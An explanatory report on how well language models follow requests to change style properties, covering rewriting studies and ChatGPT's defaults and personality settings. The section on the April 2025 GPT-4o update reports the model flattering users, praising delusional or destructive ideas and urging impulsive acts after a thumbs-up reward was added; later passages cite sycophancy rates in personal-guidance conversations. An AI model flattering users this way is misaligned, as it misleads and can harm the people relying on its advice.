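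Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change. A text that changes as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one therefore scores 0.71 rather than 0.5.

The published scoring is a little more lenient than the example. Since the model never receives the numbers, Chang and colleagues sort the requested and actual changes into the bands that "slightly" and "much" define before scoring them. A rise of 0.3 in difficulty falls in the same band as a rise of 0.4, so the shortfall in the example should not count.

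### Better calibration in larger models, but not fewer side effects

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the level of each property at random. GPT-4.1 had the lowest error of any model on a single attempt, at 0.429. Larger models were better at getting the size of a change right. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version.

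Orthogonality hardly improved with model size. The best median, from Llama 3.3 70B, was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the typical rewrite moved slightly further sideways than toward the goal.

Chang and colleagues treat all of this sideways movement as side effects, but some of it may come from making the requested changes in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user asks for a text to be 0.4 harder and 0.4 more formal, and the model makes it 0.4 harder but no more formal. The model has changed only a property the user asked it to change, yet orthogonality is 0.71 because the text moved along one axis instead of the diagonal. The main test requested changes to three properties at a time and left only one alone, so its scores mix side effects with imbalances between the requested changes.

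Requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality give clearer evidence. In these cases, Chang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites drifted from informal and easy towards formal and hard. When the model made a text harder to read, it usually made it more formal too.

This tendency helps when a request changes difficulty and formality in the same direction, and hurts when it changes them in opposite directions, such as asking for harder but less formal text. Llama 3.3 70B's median steering error was 0.404 in the first case and 0.535 in the second. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test had the same weakness.

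One of the paper's examples shows how making a text more formal can make it harder to read. Llama 3.1 8B was asked to make a Reddit post about a friend's goodbye party more formal but easier to read. It replaced pronouns with nouns, which raised the formality score. The girl the writer likes became "the individual in question", and the night out became a "nocturnal excursion". But the average word grew from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which adds about seven grades to the reading level.

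A writer can avoid this by using shorter sentences, so the formulas don't force the two properties to change together. Chang and colleagues also checked whether the link came from the source texts. They compared correlations between properties in the sources with correlations in Llama 3.1 8B's changes, counting only the part of those changes that neither the source nor the request explained. Many correlations had opposite signs in the two sets, which suggests that the model adds links of its own. They describe the check as small-scale, and it covers only one model.

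### Better prompts and repeated attempts

Changing the prompt improved calibration more than it reduced side effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt no longer included the instruction not to change anything else and instead gave specific advice, such as using fewer contractions. That instruction seems to have made the model change too little of what the user wanted changed. It did reduce orthogonality somewhat, but the scores stayed high under every prompt.

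Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one. Llama can therefore produce better rewrites than it usually does. Beyond four attempts, each doubling lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so going from 4 attempts to 128 could have lowered it by no more than about 0.16, using 32 times the computation.

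Choosing the best attempt also requires numerical targets. The program in the experiment had them, but a user who types "a bit more formal" gives none, so a product would first have to estimate them.

### Training on the steering error

Reinforcement learning can make the better rewrites more common, so that one attempt is enough. Chang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with only two properties, reading difficulty and formality. The training set had 384 texts with eight goals each. Every goal was to change one property and keep the other fixed. The reward increased as the steering error decreased.

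For each training prompt, the model wrote 64 rewrites, and the program kept the eight best and the eight worst. As with L1, training then reinforced the rewrites with above-average rewards. An extra term used the same log-probability ratios as DPO, but the rewards also measured how much better one rewrite was than another. The term therefore pushed the gap between two rewrites' ratios to match the gap between their rewards. The main training run took about a day and a half on four graphics processors.

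These are the average scores on 1,024 requests about 64 new texts, again with one property to change and one to leave alone:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
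| Rewarded for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error cut it by 60%, to well below the best of 128 attempts. All of the gain came from better calibration, since average orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's running text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but in its table of results that figure belongs to the best of 128 attempts.)

The untrained model's low orthogonality is misleading, because a model can avoid side effects by leaving the text unchanged. An exact copy of the source has no sideways movement, but it also makes none of the requested change, so its miscalibration is exactly 1. Llama 3.1 8B returned the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests, and its average miscalibration of 0.986 was barely better than if it had copied every text.

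If the copies count as 0, the other 889 rewrites had an average orthogonality of about 0.169, slightly worse than the trained model's 0.160. The trained model never copied, and its rewrites shared much less wording with the source. The average BLEU score, which measures this overlap and is 1 for identical texts, fell from 0.864 to 0.529. So the trained model made much larger changes with about the same proportion of side effects.

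The last two rows of the table show why the reward needs both components. A model rewarded only for low miscalibration gets the same reward for a harder text however much its formality changes, and its orthogonality more than doubled. A model rewarded only for low orthogonality gets no reward for making the requested change, or even for moving in the right direction. If the user wants a text 0.4 harder and the model makes it 0.2 easier without changing its formality, orthogonality is 0 and miscalibration is 1.5. This model's average miscalibration of 1.463, in the last row, is worse than if it had returned every text unchanged. Chang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that training goes wrong where very different rewrites earn equal rewards.

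Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both properties, a kind of request it had not seen in training. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.216 when the two changes went in the same direction and 0.330 when they went in opposite directions. After training, it was 0.322 and 0.317. They take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the properties more independently. But the gap narrowed almost entirely because results for same-direction requests got worse. Copying may again have made the model look better than it was before training, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

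### What the formulas miss

A rewrite can score well on a formality formula even if few users would want it. In one test, models were asked to make a news article about a television talent show much more informal. The untrained model copied the article, while the trained model wrote that the singer Natalia Kills was "just totally getting roasted on Twitter" and filled the text with "like" and "you know". Adverbs rose from 4.3% of the words to 14.2% and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%, which lowered the formality score to the bottom of the scale.

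As a side effect, the filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, and the formula's reading level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6. Many readers would probably still find the chatty version easier, or at least no harder.

To check the formulas, Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two versions was longer, harder, more formal or more varied in vocabulary. Its answers matched the formulas in 84% of cases for length, 73% for difficulty and formality, and 67% for lexical diversity; guessing would match about 50%. This suggests the formulas measure something related to what a reader notices, if a small language model is a fair substitute for a reader. Chang and colleagues chose these formulas because they are easy to audit, and the same three measures would work with better scores for the properties.

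Some goals may also be impossible to reach. The test ensures that each property can move in the requested direction, but not that any text can have all four requested values. A SteerLM user can likewise request an impossible combination. No human editors tried the same requests, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.452 a skilled writer could remove.

The standard prompt included an instruction to leave everything else unchanged, so a change in formality was clearly a failure to follow instructions. Most people don't add that instruction. Someone who asks for a harder text may be happy for it to become more formal, or may not care. The model needs a default for the properties they don't mention, and leaving them unchanged is only one option.

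Chang and colleagues tested the trained model only on single rewriting requests. They didn't test it on conversations in which a user corrects the result, or on ordinary questions. Training could have reduced the model's default helpfulness, because the reward depended on two formulas and didn't directly include accuracy or good prose. Default helpfulness fell when Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a model under a token budget.

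### Asking for humour and persuasiveness together

Users also want to set properties that no simple formula can measure. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of such properties: humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. They chose pairs that should be independent. For example, a text can be polite whether or not it is clear.

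The prompt gave the model a level from 0 to 4 for one property or for both. For each task, the model wrote one text at every level of the tested property. GPT-4.1 then ranked the texts by comparing them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The score is the rank correlation between GPT-4.1's ranking and the requested levels. For humor, for instance, it is 1 if each higher level produced a funnier text, and 0 if the ranking was unrelated to the requested levels.

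The table gives the average scores for 75 story prompts. The figure before each arrow is for a request that set only the named property. The figure after it is for requests that also set the other property in the pair, at a random level:

| Property | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (with persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.33 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness (with humour) | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.93 → 0.83 |
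| Clarity (with politeness) | 0.45 → −0.07 | 0.92 → 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Politeness (with clarity) | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.72 | 0.96 → 0.92 |

Every score fell when the prompt set a second property, by amounts ranging from 0.04 for humour in Qwen's stories to 0.63 for clarity in Gemma's. For formality and assertiveness, Gemma and Qwen still scored at least 0.89 on stories with both set, so the "not both" in the paper's title is too strong for the better models.

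Some of the drop may occur because the judge finds a story less funny when it is also persuasive. Labroo and colleagues ran a second version of the test that held the other property constant while varying the first, which should remove most of this effect. Llama's humour score was still only 0.36 and Gemma's 0.81, but Qwen's was 0.90, almost as high as for humour alone.

Clarity was often hard to control even on its own. When the models wrote arguments, the scores were −0.02 for Llama, 0.52 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. Models may write clearly whatever level is requested, which would give the judge few differences to rank.

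The score measures only the order of the texts. A model that made each story slightly funnier than the last would get a perfect score, even if a user who moved a humour setting from 0 to 4 would hardly notice the difference. The study also covers only prompting and models of up to 14 billion parameters. ORBIT's rotation of activations was designed to reduce this kind of interference, but Labroo and colleagues did not test any such method.

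In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu (2026) tested steering methods at three levels of detail: what to express, how to express it, and how to put it into concrete words. Control often got worse as the requests became more detailed, even when they concerned a single kind of behaviour.

### Rewriting with newer models

The newest models in Chang and colleagues' paper date from 2025. The page that hosts their code, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, lists no tested models from 2026. Later studies of rewriting use different measures, but they suggest that side effects still occur.

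The closest study is *Voice Under Revision* (2026), in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories. When given a general request to improve the text, all three models changed all 13 style features that the researchers measured, and each feature changed in the same direction for all three. The rewrites had more varied vocabulary, fewer contractions, fewer references to the writer and more elaborate punctuation. The average change was 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

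These changes show that, by default, the models substantially alter properties the prompt doesn't mention when they rewrite text. The changes aren't errors in Chang and colleagues' sense, because "improve" sets no goal for contractions or any other property. A writer who wanted to keep their own voice would have to ask for that.

Asking a model to limit its edits may not be enough to preserve a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. The models significantly changed the meaning even when the prompt included expert feedback and asked for grammar edits only.

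Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds, which none of Chang and colleagues' four formulas would detect. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tests for this in research findings and chest X-ray reports. Distortion differed between models, with a Claude 4.5 model at the high end after one rewrite and GPT-5.4 nano at the low end. In a medical report, changing "may be" to "is" could matter more to the reader than any change in formality.

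## From one default to user settings: ChatGPT and the OpenAI API

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. By 28 April it was withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users. OpenAI promised them more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Over the next eighteen months it added settings for developers and the public, and kept changing the default.

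### Why the update flattered people

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had begun to praise almost any idea users gave it, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

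OpenAI hasn't published the weights of these signals, but an invented example shows how an extra one can reverse a ranking. Suppose somebody shares a weak business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. With *w* for the weight of the ratings, the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{ratings}}.$$

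The frank answer leads 0.74 to 0.66 at *w* = 0.2 but trails 0.68 to 0.72 at *w* = 0.4. The ranking flips at *w* = 1/3, although each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same. Several small changes can add up to the same shift, which fits OpenAI's account that each part of the update had looked beneficial on its own.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went by the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. If default helpfulness is whatever users in such a test prefer, the withdrawn model may well have been the more helpful one. But those users rated answers by how they felt after reading them, without knowing how the advice would turn out.

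To reduce the flattery without retraining the model, OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. It then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier model.

In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe says it is risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. He understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so it isn't clear how much of the method was new.

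ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI wrote in the same statement that "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised to let users choose from several default personalities and to give them more control where this was safe and feasible.

The promise addresses a different problem from the one that caused the withdrawal. People differ over how warm an assistant should sound, and a setting can accommodate those differences. But a model that endorses a bad plan fails users whatever tone they prefer, and may be worst for those who enjoy the praise. OpenAI treated the two problems separately, since it also said it would change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

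### A length setting for developers

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT users a choice of personalities and gave developers who use its API a parameter called `verbosity`. Developers can set it to low, medium or high, and the default is medium.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes the parameter as a way to steer the default length of answers. Explicit instructions in the prompt take precedence over it. A user who asks for a five-paragraph essay should get five paragraphs at every level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

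The person who types the question may never see this setting. If a company sets verbosity to low in its customer-service app, its customers get shorter answers by default without having chosen them.

OpenAI published GPT-5's answers to "Why is the sky blue?" at each level. They differ in content as well as length:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 87 | 95 | 267 |
| Rayleigh scattering, red sunsets, three reasons the sky isn't violet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
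| Air molecules are much smaller than the wavelength of light | Yes | No | No |
| Scattering varies as 1/wavelength⁴ | No | Yes | No |
| Haze, polarised light, the sky on Mars, an Earth without air | No | No | Yes |

The low answer is only eight words shorter than the medium one, and the most visible difference is that the medium answer lists the reasons about violet in bullet points. The high answer is nearly three times as long. Most of the extra material covers things the question didn't ask about, such as why polarised sunglasses darken parts of the sky.

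The model wrote each answer afresh, so a developer who raises the level may lose something the lower level included. The high answer is 172 words longer than the medium one but replaces the formula with the statement that scattering "increases sharply" at shorter wavelengths.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, a guide with sample code, gives two more examples from the smaller GPT-5 mini. The figures are output tokens:

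| Request | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A Python program that sorts a million random numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

These totals presumably include hidden reasoning, which the API counts as output. The low-verbosity poem has 189 words, which would normally take about 250 tokens, fewer than its total. The length of the visible text therefore probably changes by a larger factor than the totals do.

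In the second example, verbosity changes the program itself as well as the explanation around it. The low version generates the numbers, sorts them and prints a sample. The medium version also fixes the random seed, so every run uses the same numbers, and checks that the sorted list is in order. The high version adds a choice between two sorting methods and several command-line options. A developer who chose low to get less explanation would also lose the check. In Chang and colleagues' rewriting test, an unrequested change like this would count as a side effect if one of their formulas could detect it.

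One run per level on two prompts is too little evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that the parameter reliably scales length and depth while preserving correctness and reasoning quality. The launch post reports that GPT-5 scored 99.0% on COLLIE, which tests whether text meets constraints stated in the prompt, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4.1, but there is no comparable figure for verbosity.

The post doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the parameter either. To a user, it resembles SteerLM's verbosity label, with a few fixed levels and a default chosen by the model's developer. The mechanism could be quite different, though.

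### Detail, thinking and the token cap

Developers can easily confuse verbosity with two other settings that affect how much a model writes:

| Setting | What it changes | Values for GPT-5 | If the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Detail in the answer | Low, medium, high | Medium |
| Reasoning effort | Tokens spent thinking before the answer | Minimal, low, medium, high | Medium |
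| Maximum output tokens | The point at which generation stops | A number | The model's limit of 128,000 |

OpenAI's help page on controlling response length says that verbosity influences the level of detail but does not impose a hard limit. No setting guarantees a minimum length, so a developer who needs a long answer has to ask for one in the prompt.

Because reasoning counts towards the cap, a model can reach a tight cap before it begins its answer. If GPT-5 mini used about 300 tokens reasoning about its short poem, a cap of 200 would have produced no poem. A lower verbosity level might not help, since it applies to the answer. The developer would need to reduce the reasoning effort or raise the cap.

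Separate settings let a developer ask for long thinking followed by a short answer, which L1's single length target doesn't allow. OpenAI found that raising effort above low improved results only slightly on fairly simple searches through long documents, but by several percentage points on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about charts. Later models widened the range of effort settings. GPT-5.2 accepts settings from "none", which makes it behave like a model without reasoning, to "xhigh".

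Anthropic instead uses a single effort setting, introduced with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, to control the model's thinking, visible answer and calls to outside tools. The default was high. One setting is simpler for a developer who mainly wants to spend less. But lowering it to shorten the reply also reduces thinking and tool use, so a developer who wants careful thought and a two-sentence answer still has to ask for that length in the prompt.

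### GPT-5's tone and the first personalities

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and many users disliked how it sounded. TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* describes GPT-5's tone as more functional and efficient than the supportive, friendly GPT-4o's. Some of the users who objected had relied on ChatGPT for emotional support. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and at least some of them could use it until early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Knowledge in GPTs*, it had left ChatGPT by 13 February 2026.

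In April users complained that the default was too agreeable, and in August they complained that it wasn't agreeable enough. These may have been different users, and they may also have been objecting to different properties, because someone can want a kind tone without wanting praise for a bad plan.

In *I Tried Out ChatGPT's New Personalities and It Mocked Me*, Reed lists the first personalities as Default, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. When he asked about his college football team's prospects, ChatGPT told him that "human hope is adorable". A couple of clicks later, it sounded sympathetic and earnest.

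OpenAI added the Professional, Candid and Quirky styles in November 2025, with GPT-5.1. By September 2026 the menu offered Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical alongside the default. A user picks one under "Base style and tone", and the choice applies to existing and new conversations.

More specific instructions or context usually override a ChatGPT personality. According to OpenAI's help page on the feature, emails, code and résumés follow the request and its context rather than the personality, so a user who has selected Friendly should still get plain, functional code. A saved memory or an instruction in the conversation can also reduce a personality's effect.

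The Efficient personality is the closest thing in the menu to a length setting. OpenAI's help page shows how each personality answers "Do ants farm fungi?" The default answer is 78 words long and the Efficient answer is 37. Both explain that ants grow fungus on plant material and eat it. The Efficient answer omits how ants tend the crop by weeding out other fungi, regulating humidity and protecting it from pests. That seems a reasonable cut for a yes-or-no question.

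OpenAI says personalities change ChatGPT's style but not what it can do. Its own examples show that style can affect content. The Quirky reply includes a joke that ants were running mushroom ranches "while dinosaurs were still wandering around". This is probably false, since biologists generally date the start of ant farming to about the time the dinosaurs died out, or later. The default answer contains no similar claim.

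The examples also include a response that misses the requested style. OpenAI describes Professional as using formal, polished language, but its answer to a question about rainy days begins "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed". OpenAI selected these examples to advertise the feature and hasn't published a systematic test of how closely ChatGPT follows each personality.

### Warmth, enthusiasm, lists and emoji

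Each personality combines many properties, so a user who liked the default apart from its emoji had no menu option to change only that. On 19 December 2025, OpenAI announced separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* treats the settings as an attempt to fix GPT-5's lack of warmth, and its reviewer would have preferred sliders to three fixed options.

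OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* defines the settings partly by what they should not change. Less warmth or enthusiasm should make the tone more neutral without changing the answer's length or completeness, and an answer with fewer emojis should still be complete. OpenAI is telling users not to expect the kinds of side effect that Chang and colleagues measured.

The page illustrates each setting with advice on preparing for a job interview. The warm and less warm examples both have exactly 26 words, and the two for enthusiasm both have 31. But the warm one uses ten of its words for encouragement ("You've got this. A little prep goes a long way") and the rest to recommend strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The less warm one also covers researching the company and confirming the logistics, and it is more formal, opening with "Preparation should include". Formality and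 the amount of advice therefore change along with warmth, even though the examples were written to show a change in warmth alone.

None of the four settings controls length, although the page's introduction lists brevity as something users can adjust. Users who want shorter answers in every chat can choose Efficient, which also changes the tone, or write a custom instruction.

Custom instructions are free text that ChatGPT applies to new conversations. They can cover anything a user can describe, including a word limit, but they have the same weaknesses as any other typed instruction. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* lists a 1,500-character limit for Free and Go users. On 15 July 2026, OpenAI raised the limit for paid plans to 5,000 characters, or around 800 words.

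Developers using the API set tone through the prompt, since the API has no menu of personalities. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* advises them to describe the tone, level of detail and style they want in the instructions that come before the user's message. The API also has a parameter for length.

### How one personality reached everyone else

OpenAI trained its models to follow the personalities, and in one case this changed the answers of people who hadn't chosen one. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to the Nerdy personality.

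Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference. The investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the answers with those words.

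OpenAI had applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Rewarded answers contained goblins, some of the model's answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model then used the word more readily.

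OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

The goblin case is good evidence that training a control can alter the default in a commercial product, although a stray mention of goblins does little harm. Meta's word-limit training and Zavidnyi and colleagues' token budgets also changed the defaults of small open models. Even small changes to the default matter when few responses use the control. If 2.5% of responses use a feature, its benefit is cancelled when all other responses get worse by one thirty-ninth as much as those responses improve. OpenAI caught this change because people report a word as rare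 and funny as "goblin". A slight increase in hedging or praise would be much harder to notice.

### What a setting can't change

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate defaults that people can change from rules that they can't. OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* did this by giving every rule a level of authority. No developer, user or system message could override a root-level rule. Developers could change some lower-level rules, and users could change others. Even a hint from context could override guidelines, the lowest level. Most style guidance was at this level, though OpenAI trimmed it in October 2026.

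Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of hard constraints that no instruction can lift, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Much of Claude's other behaviour is a default. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust these defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them within the limits the business sets. For example, a user might ask for blunt criticism or swearing.

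Flattery is harder to place in either scheme. Warmth is a matter of taste and should be adjustable, but honesty about a bad plan is closer to a duty. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid sycophancy and the kinds of reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. A model following it could be as affectionate as a user liked but should still tell them that the plan won't work. Whether a model does this depends on its training, because tone and judgement are easier to separate in a document than in a neural network.

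### Who uses the settings

OpenAI has published no figure for the share of people who change ChatGPT's style settings. The closest figure, 2.5% for the Nerdy personality, measures responses rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. It also doesn't show how many people use Efficient, turn off emoji or write custom instructions.

The settings could be valuable even if few people change them, since those few may be the people the default suits worst. Low use might equally mean that the people it suits worst haven't found the menu. A survey asking users what they wanted and whether they knew about the settings would help to distinguish these explanations.

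Changing settings takes some work, because the user has to notice what is bothering them, find the right menu and check whether the change helped. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) tells users that ChatGPT becomes more useful and consistent the more context and direction they give it. That is probably true, but it also makes the user do part of the work of producing a good answer, and many questions don't justify writing 800 words of instructions first.

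A company could also use settings as an excuse for a poor default, by telling people who dislike long answers that they can change them. OpenAI's record since 2025 doesn't fit this charge very well. ChatGPT had an emoji setting from December 2025, yet OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe further changes to the default for everybody:

| Date in 2026 | Change to the default |
|---|---|
| 16 March | Fewer teasers at the end of answers, such as "If you want…" |
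| 5 May | Tighter answers, with less formatting and fewer gratuitous emojis |
| 28 May | Fewer answers that are too long or full of bullet points |
| 24 June | Less templated formatting |
| 6 August | More focused answers |

These descriptions come from OpenAI and include no measurements. If they are accurate, the company spent much of 2026 removing the length and formatting that preference training tends to add, rather than leaving users to do so through settings.

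A change to the default also changes the effect of the settings. A user who selects "Fewer emojis" is asking for fewer than the default, so the same choice may have produced different answers in April and June. OpenAI can also withdraw a setting altogether, as it did on 17 March, when it retired the Nerdy personality and moved the people who had selected it to the default.

A company can improve its defaults by collecting data on the settings users choose. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature had allowed it to use their connected data without asking each time. It then made a more permissive setting the default for new connections. That setting concerned privacy rather than style, and the majority's choice isn't necessarily the right default for health records. But the same approach would work for emoji or headers, where a wrong default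 does little harm.

The strongest objection to personal settings is that some people may use them to choose flattery. Someone lonely or in a crisis might turn up warmth and enthusiasm and write a custom instruction asking ChatGPT to support whatever they decide. Figures from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by Simon Willison, suggest that sycophancy is already most common on intimate subjects. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

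One argument for the settings is that choosing "more warm" from a menu is more deliberate than tapping thumbs-up just after reading a compliment. The choice also affects only the user who makes it, whereas the ratings behind the April 2025 update changed the answers for everyone. The argument holds only if asking for warmth doesn't also make the model more agreeable. Labroo and colleagues found that asking for two properties together often weakened control over both, and OpenAI hasn't published a test of this pair.

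### Choosing less and choosing more in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was giving users more control over how long ChatGPT thinks, while letting the model decide more about how its answers look. In June, the model menu became a list of effort levels, from Instant through Medium and High to Extra High on Pro plans. The thinking slider followed in August. On 14 September, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from switching automatically from Instant to longer reasoning on Plus and Pro plans, except for safety reasons. Plus users now have to recognise when a question is hard and select a higher level themselves.

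On 7 October, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT with a feature called Intelligent UI. The model can answer with text, diagrams, side-by-side comparisons or working tools such as a calculator, and can choose among them without being asked. Paying users got it first, and the rollout to the free plan began the next day. OpenAI doesn't explain in the release notes how this automatic choice interacts with a saved preference for fewer headers and lists.
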